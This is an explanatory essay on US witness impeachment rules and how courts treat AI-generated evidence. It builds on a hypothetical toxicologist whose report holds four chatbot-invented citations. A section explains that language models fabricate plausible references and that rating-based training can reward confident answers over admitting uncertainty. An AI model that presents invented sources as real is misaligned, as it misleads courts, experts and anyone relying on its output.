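# Witness Impeachment Rules and Testimony Produced by AI Systems

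## What counts as testimony, and what a court does with it

In law, impeachment means attacking a witness's credibility, for example by showing that the witness has a stake in the outcome, told a different story earlier or has a record of dishonesty. Courts developed the rules for it with human witnesses in mind. In the last few years, judges have also had to deal with false statements produced by AI systems, and it is not obvious which of the old rules fit them.

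In a hypothetical case, a factory worker sues a solvent manufacturer over liver damage, and the worker's lawyers hire a toxicologist, whose report cites forty sources. Someone on the manufacturer's side looks up all forty and finds thirty-six. The other four do not exist. Their journals and most of their authors are real, but the page numbers lead to unrelated articles. The toxicologist admits that she asked a chatbot for some extra references. Her report also contains blood test results, an estimate of how much solvent the worker breathed in, and several pages of reasoning based on real studies. What should the judge do with the rest of the report?

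The judge could exclude the whole report, strike only the paragraphs that depend on the missing sources, allow a corrected version, or let the toxicologist testify and leave the manufacturer's lawyer to raise the four missing sources on cross-examination. Excluding the whole report punishes the worker, who did nothing wrong, and loses blood tests that nobody disputes. Leaving the question to the jury assumes that jurors with no training in toxicology can judge how much four missing sources should weaken a dose estimate.

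### Witnesses, experts and hearsay

A witness is a person who gives evidence under oath. Testimony is what that person says in court, in sworn questioning before trial (a deposition), or in a signed sworn statement. US federal courts follow the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (House Judiciary Committee, 2025), and most states follow the same rules or a modified version. Rule 603 requires an oath in a form meant to impress the duty to be truthful on the witness's conscience.

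An ordinary witness may offer opinions only if they rest on the witness's own perception ("he looked drunk"). An expert witness, someone with special knowledge, skill, experience, training or education, may give opinions about things the expert never saw, if those opinions pass the reliability test in Rule 702. An expert may also base an opinion on material that would not be admissible as evidence, if others in the field would reasonably rely on it. Rule 705 normally lets an expert state an opinion without first explaining the underlying data, so the jury might never learn that the toxicologist had a reference list unless the other side brings it up.

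The other side does that in cross-examination, when its lawyer questions the witness. The lawyer may ask leading questions and ask about anything that affects the witness's credibility.

Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove the truth of its content. Courts generally exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the person who made the statement, called the declarant. The federal definition covers only a *person's* assertions, so US courts hold that a machine cannot be a declarant. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, points out in an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the culprit. The hearsay rule would normally exclude this testimony if the officer had heard the same thing from a neighbour.

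### Admissibility and weight

Admissibility is the judge's decision whether the jury may consider a piece of evidence. Weight is how much the jury believes it. *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence* (Grossman and Grimm, 2025) describes the judge as a gatekeeper and stresses that the jury may entirely disregard evidence the judge admits. In a trial without a jury, the judge decides both, which blurs the distinction somewhat because a judge who excludes a report has usually read it.

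Most evidence is easy to admit. It has to be relevant, meaning that it makes some fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable. Under Rule 403, the judge can still exclude relevant evidence if a danger such as unfair prejudice or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof.

If the judge admits the toxicologist's report, Rule 104(e) preserves the manufacturer's right to attack its weight before the jury. If the judge excludes the report, the jury never hears it, and a worker with no expert evidence on what caused the damage will usually lose before trial.

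### Two standards of proof

How sure does the judge have to be before letting evidence in? There are two answers, and they depend on the question.

For most preliminary questions, which fall under Rule 104(a), the party offering the evidence must show that the necessary facts are more likely than not true, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. The rule itself contains no standard, so the Supreme Court adopted this one in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987). The judge may consider almost anything, including material that the jury could never see.

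Rule 104(b) is more lenient. It applies when evidence is relevant only if some other fact is true, and the judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find that fact from the evidence. The Supreme Court explained this standard in *Huddleston v. United States* (1988).

Grossman and Grimm illustrate the lenient standard with a disputed email. Party A sues Party B for defamation over an email to A's employer that accuses A of embezzlement. B replies that someone else faked it with software. The email proves nothing against B unless B wrote it. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury *could* find that B more likely than not wrote it. If so, the jury sees the email and decides for itself who wrote it.

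Courts don't put numbers on this, but suppose the judge thinks there is a 30 percent chance that B wrote the email. Under Rule 104(b), the jury still sees the email if reasonable jurors could conclude from the same evidence that the chance is above 50 percent. Under Rule 104(a), the judge's own 30 percent estimate would keep it out.

The standards differ because jurors can judge some kinds of evidence better than others. EDRM's *My Old Friend, “Conditional Relevance,” May Not Be Dead* (2026) quotes the federal rulemaking committee's note that a jury is in as good a position as the court to judge relevance. Jurors will ignore an email they decide is a forgery, but they may have no way of noticing that a confident expert's scientific opinion is unsound, which is a good reason to hold expert evidence to the stricter standard.

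Some courts have confused the two tests, treating requirements of admissibility as mere "conditions" and applying the lenient test to them. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, gives examples in his *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). The problem was common enough with experts that the rulemakers amended Rule 702 in 2023 to include the words "more likely than not". The committee now proposes to write the same standard into Rule 104(a) and to apply the lenient one to every question of relevance. The public can comment until February 15, 2027, according to U.S. Courts, so the existing wording still applies.

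The difference between the standards matters a great deal for AI. A party who offers a printout of a chatbot's answer has to show that it is authentic, meaning that the chatbot produced it. The lenient standard applies here and is easy to meet. Authenticity doesn't establish that the answer is correct, which is a separate question.

The manufacturer's lawyer will point to the four references and argue that the toxicologist's opinion lacks a sufficient basis, which is a Rule 702 question for the judge. The worker's lawyer will reply that the opinion stands without them and that at worst she was sloppy, which goes to the weight of her testimony.

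### Three ways AI reaches a court

Which rules apply also depends on how the AI came into the case.

One way is **direct output**, where a party puts an AI system's answer before the court with no expert to vouch for it, either as a document or through someone who merely ran the program. Furman's example is facial recognition evidence from a person who "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. Rule 702 does not clearly apply, because there is no expert. A draft Rule 707, not adopted, would extend Rule 702's tests to such output. People disagree about how often this happens. A witness whose testimony U.S. Courts (2026) published for a January hearing had searched the case law and found no attempt to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told Furman's committee that AI evidence without expert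 testimony is already a problem, especially in criminal cases. Both may be right, because the search covered only generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, and not facial recognition. Many trial rulings also never reach a database.

Another is **expert analysis**, where an expert relies on an AI system to reach a conclusion. For example, an art historian might use a program that compares two paintings for similarity and then testify that one copies the other. Rule 702 plainly applies, and the opposing party can cross-examine the expert about the tool, though the expert may not be able to explain it fully.

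The last is **drafting**. An expert or a lawyer uses a language model to write text or find sources, then signs the result and takes responsibility for it. Nobody offers the AI's output as evidence, and often the court learns that AI was used only when a reference can't be found. The toxicologist's four sources are an example. It also matters who signed, because an expert's report sets out evidence, while a lawyer's brief is argument whose citations a judge can check in a law library.

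A single report can involve more than one of these. If the toxicologist had also used a machine-learning model to estimate the worker's exposure, that estimate would be expert analysis and her reference list would still be drafting. A fault in the list would not by itself show a fault in the model.

Deepfakes raise a separate question, authenticity, because the parties dispute whether the recorded event happened at all. Grossman and Grimm distinguish "acknowledged" AI evidence, which everyone agrees an AI system made, from "unacknowledged" evidence, which one side presents as a genuine recording and the other calls a fabrication.

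### Why a language model invents a citation

A language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict which piece of text is likely to come next. It writes by making that prediction repeatedly. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes invented citations to this training, which favours fluent and plausible text over accurate text.

References are easy to imitate because they have a fixed form and each part narrows down the next. If a user asks for a study linking a solvent to liver damage, the model can supply surnames that are common in that literature, a title in the field's usual vocabulary, a journal that publishes such work and a reasonable year. The model can predict all of these without checking whether the combination exists. It will often get the reference for a famous article right, since the training text repeats it many times. For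 an obscure point, there may be no such reference to reproduce, and the model puts one together.

A later stage of training, in which developers adjust models according to human ratings, can make this worse by penalising "I don't know" and rewarding confident, well-formed answers.

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes references to papers that do not exist from references to real papers with the wrong authors, title, year or other details. It cites Ansari's analysis of papers from a leading 2025 AI conference, which found that 66 of 100 bad references were completely fabricated. Courts also see a third error, in which the source is real but does not support the claim. This is harder to catch because someone has to read the source, not just confirm that it exists.

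*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* cites an early test in which 55 percent of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18 percent of those from GPT-4 were entirely made up. Both models are long out of date, so the figures are no guide to current ones. Even a model connected to a database of publications can still garble the details of a reference while processing search results, according to *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026). Invented references also get past specialists. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) reports that nearly 300 papers from 2024 and 2025 at language technology conferences contained at least one, and it prints examples from accepted papers. If reviewers in that field missed them, it is not surprising that a toxicologist or a judge would too.

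### Lying, carelessness and mechanical error

A false statement can reach a court because someone lied, because someone was careless, or because a machine went wrong. Each cause supports a different conclusion about whatever else came from the same source.

Judges and legislators built the rules about witnesses around two human failings, lying and carelessness. A witness who lies knows the truth and has a reason to hide it, and that reason may well extend to the rest of the testimony. A careless witness believes the false statement but failed to check it, and may have failed to check others. The oath is meant to discourage lying, and cross-examination can expose either failing.

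A language model that cites a non-existent article has no motive to mislead the court and no duty to check its answers. How much the error reveals about its other answers depends on how the system tends to fail, since it might be poor at obscure references but very good at arithmetic. The law has some rules for machines, such as Rule 901(b)(9), which covers evidence that a process or system "produces an accurate result", but that rule concerns authenticity and has a low threshold.

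The categories also overlap when citations are invented. The chatbot made the mechanical error, and the toxicologist was careless to sign the report without looking the articles up. If she knew that they did not exist, she lied. The four references look the same in either case, so the judge cannot tell from the report alone whether she lied and will have to hear from her.

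## How a human witness is impeached

If the toxicologist testifies, the manufacturer's lawyer can attack her credibility using methods that courts developed long before AI chatbots. These methods are easier to follow with an ordinary witness. Suppose the manufacturer calls Hobbs, a forklift driver at the factory, who testifies that one afternoon in March, two years ago, he saw the worker cleaning a solvent tank without a mask. If the jury believes him, it may blame the liver damage on the worker's own carelessness.

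Hobbs's testimony could be wrong for four reasons. He may be lying (insincerity), he may not have seen clearly (poor perception), or he may have the wrong day or the wrong man in mind (poor memory). He may also mean something different from what the jury understands. If "without a mask" means without the full-face mask that the factory recommends, the worker could have been wearing a smaller one (unclear expression). Each method of impeachment brings out one or more of these weaknesses.

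The methods also differ in whether a lawyer may prove the point only by questioning the witness or may also bring **extrinsic evidence**. Extrinsic evidence is any proof other than the witness's own answers, such as a document, a recording or a second witness.

Rule 607 lets any party attack a witness's credibility, including the party that called the witness. Older law generally barred parties from impeaching their own witnesses, on the theory that a party vouched for the witnesses it called. The manufacturer can therefore impeach Hobbs if he changes his story on the stand.

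### Bias

A biased witness has a reason to favour one side, such as money, family, fear or a grudge. Hobbs's wife works in the manufacturer's sales office, and he has applied for a job there. The worker's lawyer may ask him about both facts. If he denies them, the lawyer may produce the job application or call someone from the sales office.

No federal rule sets out when a party may prove bias, but the Supreme Court upheld the use of bias evidence in *United States v. Abel* (1984). In that bank robbery case, a defence witness contradicted the prosecution's main witness. The trial judge let prosecutors show that the defence witness and the defendant belonged to the same secret prison gang, whose members had to lie to protect each other. The Supreme Court reasoned that bias is almost always relevant because it affects how far the jury should trust the witness.

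A criminal defendant's right to explore a witness's bias comes partly from the Constitution. In *Davis v. Alaska* (1974), the key prosecution witness was a teenager on probation for burglary, who may have identified the defendant to turn police suspicion away from himself. Alaska kept juvenile records confidential, but the Supreme Court held that the defence could ask about the probation.

Bias mainly exposes insincerity. It can also distort honest testimony, because Hobbs may have noticed the worker's lapses and overlooked everyone else's.

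### Limited capacity

Hobbs is short-sighted, had left his glasses in his locker, and saw the tank through a steamed-up window from forty metres away. These facts cast doubt on what he could see, but they don't suggest that he is dishonest. The lawyer may ask him about them and may also introduce outside evidence, such as an optician's record or a photograph of the window.

Federal courts have no special rule for impeaching a witness over alcohol or drug use and apply the ordinary tests of relevance and unfair prejudice. They generally allow evidence that a witness was drunk or on drugs during the event or while testifying. They are much warier of general evidence that a witness is addicted, because jurors may treat addiction as a moral failing and learn nothing about what the witness saw.

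Even a serious defect rarely keeps a witness off the stand. Rule 601 presumes that everyone is competent to testify, so Hobbs's eyesight affects only how much weight the jury gives his testimony.

### Character for untruthfulness

A lawyer can also try to show that the witness is the kind of person who lies. Rule 608 allows two ways of doing this, each with its own limit.

Under Rule 608(a), the worker's lawyer may call another witness, perhaps Hobbs's former supervisor, to testify that Hobbs has a reputation for untruthfulness or that, in the supervisor's opinion, he is untruthful. The supervisor may not tell the jury about particular lies.

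Rule 608(b) covers particular lies. When Hobbs applied for his job at the factory, he claimed a forklift licence that he did not have. Because this bears on his truthfulness, the judge may let the worker's lawyer ask him about it on cross-examination if the lawyer has a good-faith basis for the question. If Hobbs denies it, the lawyer may press him but may not put the application form in evidence or call the personnel manager to prove the lie. Lawyers call this having to "take the answer".

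The ban exists to save time and keep the jury's attention on the case, even though it can leave the jury with a false denial that a single document would disprove. Without it, the court could end up holding a second trial about a job application, with its own witnesses and excuses, that would show only that Hobbs once lied about something else.

The ban applies only when the lawyer is trying to prove bad character. If the job application also showed bias, for example because Hobbs's brother-in-law had knowingly approved it for the manufacturer, the lawyer could offer the form to prove the bias.

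### An earlier judge's finding that the witness lied

Three years ago Hobbs testified at a hearing over another employee's injury, and the judge wrote that his account was not believable. May the worker's lawyer bring this up?

The lawyer may not show the jury the judge's opinion to prove that Hobbs is a liar, because the opinion is extrinsic evidence of a specific lie and is also hearsay. It is less settled whether the lawyer may mention the judge's finding in a question. In *United States v. Davis* (1999), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia limited questioning to the underlying conduct and barred references to what an official investigation had concluded about it. Under that approach, the lawyer could ask Hobbs whether he lied at the hearing but could not add that a judge thought so. In *United States v. Dawson* (2006), the federal appeals court in Chicago let the trial judge decide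 whether a lawyer may ask if an earlier judge had disbelieved the witness.

In *United States v. Cedeño* (2011), the appeals court in New York listed several considerations, including whether the witness lied under oath, whether the lie concerned something important, how long ago it happened, whether the two cases involve similar subjects, and whether the witness had a similar motive both times. The court also considered whether the earlier judge doubted the witness in general or only on one point. These are sensible questions because a judge may reject testimony for reasons other than lying. If the earlier judge only thought that Hobbs had confused two dates, the finding is evidence about his memory, but a jury that heard only "a judge did not believe him" would probably think he had lied.

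### Criminal convictions

Rule 609 allows a party to prove a witness's convictions with outside evidence, usually a certified court record. How readily a court admits a conviction depends on the crime, the age of the conviction and who the witness is.

| Conviction | Witness | When the jury hears of it |
|---|---|---|
| Any crime that required proof of a dishonest act or false statement | Anyone | Automatically, with no weighing by the judge |
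| Any other crime punishable by more than a year in prison | Anyone except a defendant in a criminal trial | Unless the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof |
| Any other crime punishable by more than a year in prison | A defendant testifying at their own criminal trial | Only if its value as proof outweighs the prejudice to the defendant |
| Any of these, when more than ten years have passed since conviction or release, whichever is later | Anyone | Only if specific facts show that its value substantially outweighs the prejudice, and the other side had written notice |

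Hobbs has a four-year-old conviction for making a false insurance claim, and the jury will hear about it even though the crime was minor. He also served two years for assault, finishing six years ago. The judge would have to weigh whether to admit that conviction. It has little bearing on his truthfulness, but the test favours admitting it because he is not on trial.

The usual argument for treating an assault as evidence of untruthfulness is that people who commit serious crimes put their own interests above the law and may do the same with the oath. Northeastern Law's *In My Opinion* calls this logic dubious because it treats every crime as a lie told to society, and notes that felons once could not testify at all. States differ on the rule, and Montana does not allow impeachment by criminal conviction.

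The objection to impeaching a witness with a past conviction is strongest when the witness is the defendant, because jurors may use the conviction to decide that the defendant committed the new crime too. In a federal drug and firearms case in Michigan, Magidson (2015) argued for the defence in *Motion in Limine to Prohibit Use of “Felon” in the Felon in Possession Charge* that two of the defendant's earlier convictions and two of the new charges involved marijuana. A juror who heard about those convictions would have trouble using them only to judge his honesty. Defendants who fear this may choose not to testify, so the jury never hears their own account.

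The federal rulemakers want to make such convictions harder to use. Their amendment would admit a conviction that did not involve dishonesty against a testifying defendant only if its value as proof *substantially* outweighs the prejudice. Furman reported in 2025 that his committee had rejected two bolder ideas, abolishing Rule 609 and ending impeachment by convictions unrelated to falsity. In a draft note quoted by the American Association for Justice (2026), a trial lawyers' group, the committee ties the stricter test to the accused's constitutional right to testify. The amendment would also end the ten-year period at the date of trial, because courts have variously used the indictment, the start of trial and the day the witness testifies.

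The committee acted because many courts had misapplied the existing test and admitted convictions that resembled the crime charged or were otherwise inflammatory. Appeals seldom correct the mistake because, under *Luce v. United States* (1984), defendants cannot appeal such a ruling unless they testify, and the ruling deters some from testifying. The committee received fifteen public comments, and Furman reports that all but one strongly supported the change. The committee approved the amendment by seven votes to two on May 7, 2026, with the Justice Department in favour.

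The amendment is not yet law. The Standing Committee, which supervises the committees for each set of federal rules, approved it unanimously in June and asked the Judicial Conference (2026), the federal judges' policymaking body, to send it to the Supreme Court. Law360's *New Rule On Invoking Defendant's Past Convictions Hits Snag* reports a setback. Even if the Conference sends the amendment on, it cannot take effect before December 2027, because the Supreme Court must adopt it and Congress must have time to review it. For now, judges apply the tests in the table.

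### Earlier inconsistent statements

A week after the March afternoon, Hobbs told a safety inspector that the worker "had his mask on", but he now testifies that the worker did not. The inconsistency shows that he was wrong at least once, though the jury cannot tell from that alone whether he lied, forgot or meant a different kind of mask.

The worker's lawyer may ask Hobbs about the earlier statement and may also prove it through the inspector's notes or testimony. The American Association for Justice's *Rule Changes Effective Dec. 1, 2024* explains that, since that date, Federal Rule 613 has required the lawyer to give the witness a chance to explain or deny the statement before offering outside proof of it, unless the judge orders otherwise. The older federal text let the explanation come later, which could mean calling the witness back. Utah has made the same change, according to Utah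 Courts' *Rules of Evidence*. Asking Hobbs first can save time, because he may admit the statement and explain it.

Until this month, the jury could usually treat the inspector's notes only as a reason to trust Hobbs less, not as proof that the worker wore a mask. Used as proof, the notes would be hearsay, and the old Rule 801(d)(1)(A) made an exception only when the witness had given the earlier statement under oath at a formal proceeding such as a trial or deposition. On request, the judge had to tell jurors to observe this limit, but probably few people can.

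On April 8, 2026, the Supreme Court (2026) adopted an amendment that drops the oath requirement. Under the amendment, any earlier statement that is inconsistent with the witness's testimony can be used to prove the fact it describes, as long as the witness testifies and can be cross-examined about it. The Court set an effective date of December 1, 2026 for new cases and, where just and practicable, for pending ones. Congress could have stopped the change only by passing a law, which it seldom does with evidence rules, so the amendment should now be in force.

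This change could decide the worker's case. Previously, if nobody else saw the tank being cleaned, the worker's lawyer could discredit Hobbs but would still need other evidence that the worker wore a mask. The inspector's notes now count as that evidence. The change matters even more in criminal trials, where a witness may accuse someone to the police and then withdraw the accusation in court. Before the change, a prosecutor whose only evidence was the first statement might have lost before the jury began to deliberate.

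The justification is that the usual objection to hearsay doesn't apply, because Hobbs is in the courtroom to deny or explain the statement while the jury watches. The rulemakers who drafted the original federal rules wanted the same broad exception. Furman notes that many states, including California, already follow it. Colorado does something similar, and its rules committee thought the federal text was moving closer to Colorado's own (Colorado Judicial Branch, 2025). The federal committee backed the change by eight votes to one, and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers supported it. The change helps prosecutors, but a defendant can also use a prosecution witness's earlier statement to prove innocence.

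Even with the amendment, the judge can exclude an inconsistent statement under Rule 403, and the jury still has to decide whether Hobbs said what the inspector wrote down. The amendment weakens an older restriction, under which courts stopped a party from calling a hostile witness merely to "impeach" the witness with a statement that the jury could not otherwise hear. That restriction has much less purpose if the jury may use the statement as proof.

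### Contradiction, and the limit on side issues

The simplest attack is to prove that the witness is wrong. Hobbs claims to have seen the worker at three o'clock, but the factory's gate records show that Hobbs left at one that day. The worker's lawyer may put the records in evidence. Contradiction can expose any of the four weaknesses, but it does not by itself show which one caused the error.

Hobbs also testified that he stopped for coffee at a petrol station on his way to work that day. The station was closed for repairs that week. The worker's lawyer may ask him about the closure but normally may not call the station's owner to prove it. Lawyers call such a fact **collateral** because it matters to the case only as a way of contradicting the witness.

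The traditional test comes from an English case, *Attorney-General v. Hitchcock* (1847). A party may bring outside evidence against a witness's answer only if it could have proved the same fact for some reason other than contradicting the witness. The gate records meet this test because they would be relevant even if Hobbs had never mentioned the time, but evidence that the petrol station was closed does not. The federal rules don't name a collateral-matter rule, but federal judges reach much the same results by weighing the value of the evidence against the delay and confusion it would cause.

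Some details fall between the two. Suppose Hobbs says he was driving the yellow forklift when he passed the window, and repair records show that it was in a workshop across town. The forklift's colour has nothing to do with liver damage, but someone who really drove past that window would hardly be wrong about which machine he was in. Many courts would allow the proof because it casts doubt on his whole account of the scene.

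A witness's own testimony can also make otherwise barred evidence admissible. If Hobbs volunteers, in answer to the manufacturer's lawyer, that he has never lied to an employer, many courts will let the other side disprove it with the job application. Rule 608(b) doesn't bar the application then, because it is offered to contradict his testimony and the rule's ban applies only to proof of character. Courts are less willing to allow this when the cross-examiner drew out the claim, since lawyers could otherwise get around the ban by asking a question that prompts one.

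### Impeaching someone who never takes the stand

Suppose instead that Hobbs died before trial. The manufacturer had questioned him in a deposition, where the worker's lawyer could cross-examine him. The judge admits the transcript under an exception to the hearsay rule, so the jury has his account, but nobody can ask him at trial about his eyesight or his wife's job.

Rule 806 lets the opposing party attack an absent declarant's credibility with any evidence that would be admissible if the declarant had testified. The worker's lawyer may prove bias, poor eyesight and the insurance conviction, and may offer the inspector's notes even though Hobbs never had a chance to explain them. Rule 613 usually requires that chance, but Rule 806 waives the requirement because an absent declarant cannot be given it. The notes can be used only to impeach, because the amended Rule 801(d)(1)(A) applies only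 to a witness who testifies and faces cross-examination.

The false job application is a harder case. A lawyer may ask a live witness about a specific lie but may not prove it with outside evidence. A dead witness cannot be asked, so if Rule 608(b) is applied literally, the jury never hears of the lie. The Philadelphia appeals court accepted that result in *United States v. Saada* (2000). The absent declarant was a former judge who had lost his post for misconduct, and the court held that prosecutors should not have been allowed to prove the misconduct. The appeals court in New York had earlier suggested that outside evidence might be acceptable when questioning is impossible. The New York court's view seems fairer to the party facing the statement, who has already lost the chance to cross-examine, but it risks the side trials that Rule 608(b) exists to prevent.

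### Repairing a witness's credibility

The manufacturer may try to restore Hobbs's credibility only after someone has attacked it. Courts do not let a party use the jury's time to prove that its witness is honest before anyone has challenged the witness's honesty.

The response to an impeachment must also address the specific attack. Sometimes the witness can simply explain. When the manufacturer's lawyer questions Hobbs again, Hobbs might say that the inspector asked about the morning, when the worker did have a mask on. If the attack was on his character for truthfulness, Rule 608(a) lets the manufacturer call witnesses to testify that he is truthful. Such testimony would not answer the point about his glasses, because his honesty has no bearing on how well he could see.

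An earlier statement that matches the testimony may help too. If Hobbs told his sister on the evening of the event that the worker had no mask, Rule 801(d)(1)(B) allows that statement in answer to a charge that he recently made up his story or acted from an improper motive. The jury may also treat it as proof that the worker had no mask. In *Tome v. United States* (1995), the Supreme Court held that a consistent statement can rebut such a charge only if the witness made it before the alleged motive arose. If the alleged motive is Hobbs's application to the manufacturer for a job, he must have spoken to his sister before he applied, because only then does the statement help to show that the application did not shape his story.

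Since 2014 the rule has also covered consistent statements that answer an attack on another ground, such as a faulty memory. It does not specify which statements properly answer which attack, so judges must decide that from older case law.

### What the jury is left with

Hobbs's testimony remains in evidence after the impeachment. The jury has heard about his wife's job, his missing glasses, his conviction and his conversation with the inspector, but it may still believe that he saw a man without a mask. Judges commonly tell jurors that they may accept all of a witness's testimony, part of it or none.

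A judge will sometimes remove testimony altogether, but not for an ordinary lie. Even under the old maxim "false in one thing, false in everything", the harshest rule courts have applied to a lying witness, the jury decided whether to discard the testimony. If Hobbs refused to answer proper questions on cross-examination about what he saw, however, the judge could strike his account because the other side had no fair chance to test it. A judge can also exclude testimony from someone with no personal knowledge of the event, and very occasionally a court rejects testimony as physically impossible.

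## The maxim "false in one thing, false in everything" and its decline

Lawyers call this maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus*, or *falsus in uno* for short. If jurors find that a witness lied about one thing, the rule allows them to disbelieve everything else the witness said, though its oldest form required them to.

The maxim began as a by-product of a rule in English common law, the judge-made law that American courts inherited. The rule barred convicted felons from testifying, and perjury (lying under oath) was a felony. In *Kinard v. United States*, Judge Harris (1980) explains that because a perjury conviction disqualified a witness, jurors who caught someone committing perjury in front of them had to disregard that person's testimony too.

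That argument lost its basis once legislatures let felons testify. Today a convicted perjurer can testify in federal court, and under Rule 609 the conviction only counts against the witness's credibility. It would be strange to treat a witness who jurors think lied more harshly than one already convicted of perjury.

### Justice Story's version

The maxim appears in early American cases about ships, which judges decided without a jury. In *The Betsy*, an 1815 ruling of the U.S. Circuit Court for the District of Massachusetts, a merchant firm had supported its claim to a cargo with a false invoice and a false affidavit. Later evidence showed that half the cargo belonged to a London company. The court said it would ordinarily have accepted this evidence, and that its only difficulty was the earlier fraud. It called the maxim one of "sound morals, as well as of distributive justice".

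Justice Joseph Story of the Supreme Court wrote the best-known American statement of the maxim seven years later. The *Independencia*, a warship in the service of Buenos Aires, had captured Spanish property at sea. The Spanish side wanted the property back and argued that the ship had illegally armed and recruited in Baltimore while the United States was neutral. The Spanish side's witnesses agreed on that point but contradicted one another on much else, and some had sworn to things they must have known were false.

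In *The Santissima Trinidad*, Story considered an argument that courts should believe witnesses who agree on the main fact, whatever else they get wrong. He accepted it only with heavy qualifications. If witnesses disagree about immaterial details that an honest person could easily get wrong, he thought the likely cause was ordinary human weakness. But he did not think a witness could be honestly mistaken about the country of his birth, where he lives or whether he sailed on a particular voyage. When a witness swears falsely about something like that, Story wrote, courts "are bound" to apply the maxim, because the witness has shown that he does not care about the difference between truth and falsehood.

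The Court rejected the Spanish side's witnesses but turned to other evidence, including the captain's admission that he had enlisted men in Baltimore. The captain's own witnesses put the number at about thirty. This evidence was enough for the Court to find that he had illegally strengthened his crew. Even in Story's strict version of the maxim, then, a judge who rejects a witness may still accept the fact the witness swore to if other evidence supports it.

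Later judges turned Story's limits into conditions for applying the maxim. The District of Columbia's old jury instruction, which Harris reprints, required a wilful falsehood about a material fact (one that matters to the outcome) "about which the witness could not reasonably be mistaken".

Hobbs, the forklift driver, shows how much these conditions exclude. He was wrong about stopping for coffee, because the petrol station was closed, but that is immaterial and he may have mixed up two mornings. The gate records contradict him about three o'clock, which is material, but he could honestly misremember the hour after two years. He would not have that excuse if the records showed he had spent all of that March abroad.

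The traditional maxim does not cover careless errors, so it could apply to the toxicologist only if she knew her four references were invented. Even then, the parties could dispute whether the references were material to her opinion.

### From "must" to "may"

American judges at first applied the maxim by telling juries that they must disregard everything a witness said if they found that the witness had wilfully lied about a material matter. Harris reports that courts never widely followed this mandatory form, and that by 1980 only Georgia still used it, because a statute preserved it.

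North Carolina's highest court had rejected the maxim long before, in *State v. Spencer* (1870). At the criminal trial, the defendant's lawyer asked the judge to tell jurors that judging credibility was their special task, and that they ought to discard all the testimony of a witness who had made one false and corrupt statement. The judge gave the first instruction and refused the second, adding that jurors had no more right to discard the whole testimony than to commit perjury. Justice Settle called this language unfortunate but upheld the ruling. He wrote that the two requests contradicted each other, because a jury that has the job of judging credibility cannot also have a legal duty to reach a particular answer.

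Other courts followed the same reasoning. In *Macchia v. Marsigliano*, a trial judge had told jurors that it was their "clear duty" to disregard the entire testimony of any witness who lied. The appeals court ordered a new trial and held that the maxim is useful as logic but does not legally bind a jury. Florida rejected the mandatory form in 1934.

Some judges tried a compromise in which jurors could disregard a liar's testimony unless other evidence corroborated it. The trial judge gave this instruction in *Anthony v. Douglas* (Chief Judge Walden, 1967), a Florida car accident case. The injured man admitted at trial that he had misstated his condition at an earlier workers' compensation hearing, where he had described a much milder disability. He won $97,000. The appeals court called the instruction "doubly pernicious". It could lead jurors to think that the law forbade them to reject a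 liar whose testimony was corroborated, when they were free to do so. The court reversed because a properly instructed jury might have disbelieved the man and awarded less.

The Florida trial judge had also told jurors that the maxim applied "with less force" to unintentionally false statements, especially on matters of judgement and skill, which would have covered a careless expert. The judge partly withdrew this in the next sentence by saying that a mere mistake was not enough. The appeals court did not discuss the point.

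The surviving form of the maxim allows, but does not require, jurors to disregard everything said by a witness who deliberately lied. Just Security's *Credibility of Witnesses* (2024) reprints New York's wording as proposed for Donald Trump's criminal trial that year. *CALCRIM* (California Courts, 2020) contains California's version, and *False in One* (New Jersey Courts, 1998) contains New Jersey's. The Ninth Circuit's *Credibility of Witnesses* (2024) is a model instruction for federal criminal trials in the western states, and Senior Judge Mooney (2024) quotes Oregon's instruction in *State v. Bitz*.

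| Court | What jurors must first find | What they may then do |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Intentionally false testimony about a material fact | Disregard all of the testimony, or only the untruthful part |
| California | A deliberate lie about something significant in the case | "Consider not believing" anything the witness says, or accept the true part |
| Federal trials in the western states | Deliberate untruth about something important | Believe nothing the witness said, or accept the true part |
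| New Jersey | A deliberate lie about a fact significant to the decision | Reject all of the testimony, or believe some of it |
| Oregon | An intentional lie in part of the testimony | Distrust other parts, though they need not |

All five require a deliberate lie. California's older instruction was stricter, saying that a wilfully false witness "is to be distrusted" on other matters too, as quoted from a 2012 appeal in Alexi's *What is the test for rejecting a witness's testimony in a criminal case?* New Jersey's model warns judges not to use the words "false in one, false in all" in front of the jury. This is sensible because the slogan implies that one lie discredits all of a witness's testimony, which contradicts the instruction.

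### Why many courts dropped the instruction

Even the permissive form has had harsh critics, and the best-known attack came in a case about a railway accident. A locomotive backing up in West Virginia had cut off the hands and parts of the arms of a thirteen-month-old child. The engineer, Murdock, was the railway's main witness and the only person who saw the accident. He testified that he was keeping a lookout and that, once he recognised the object on the track as a baby, he braked, reversed the engine and put sand on the rails for grip.

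Other evidence conflicted over whether there was sand on the rails afterwards. The trial judge told the jury that the sand was not very important in itself, but that if Murdock had lied about it, they need not believe anything he said. The judge then accused Murdock of contradicting himself about whether he could have waved to some boys near the track. The jury awarded $160,000.

Judge Parker (1948), in *Virginian Ry. Co. v. Armentrout*, set the verdict aside, partly because the award was far too high. He thought that a man could easily misremember the sand after such a shock, and that the contradiction over the waving looked like a misunderstanding about words. Neither justified using the maxim, which in his view had "little or no place in modern jurisprudence". By then it meant only that jurors could disbelieve a witness they thought was lying, and they did not need a judge to tell them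 that. When a judge says it about a particular witness, jurors learn nothing new except that the judge thinks the witness lied.

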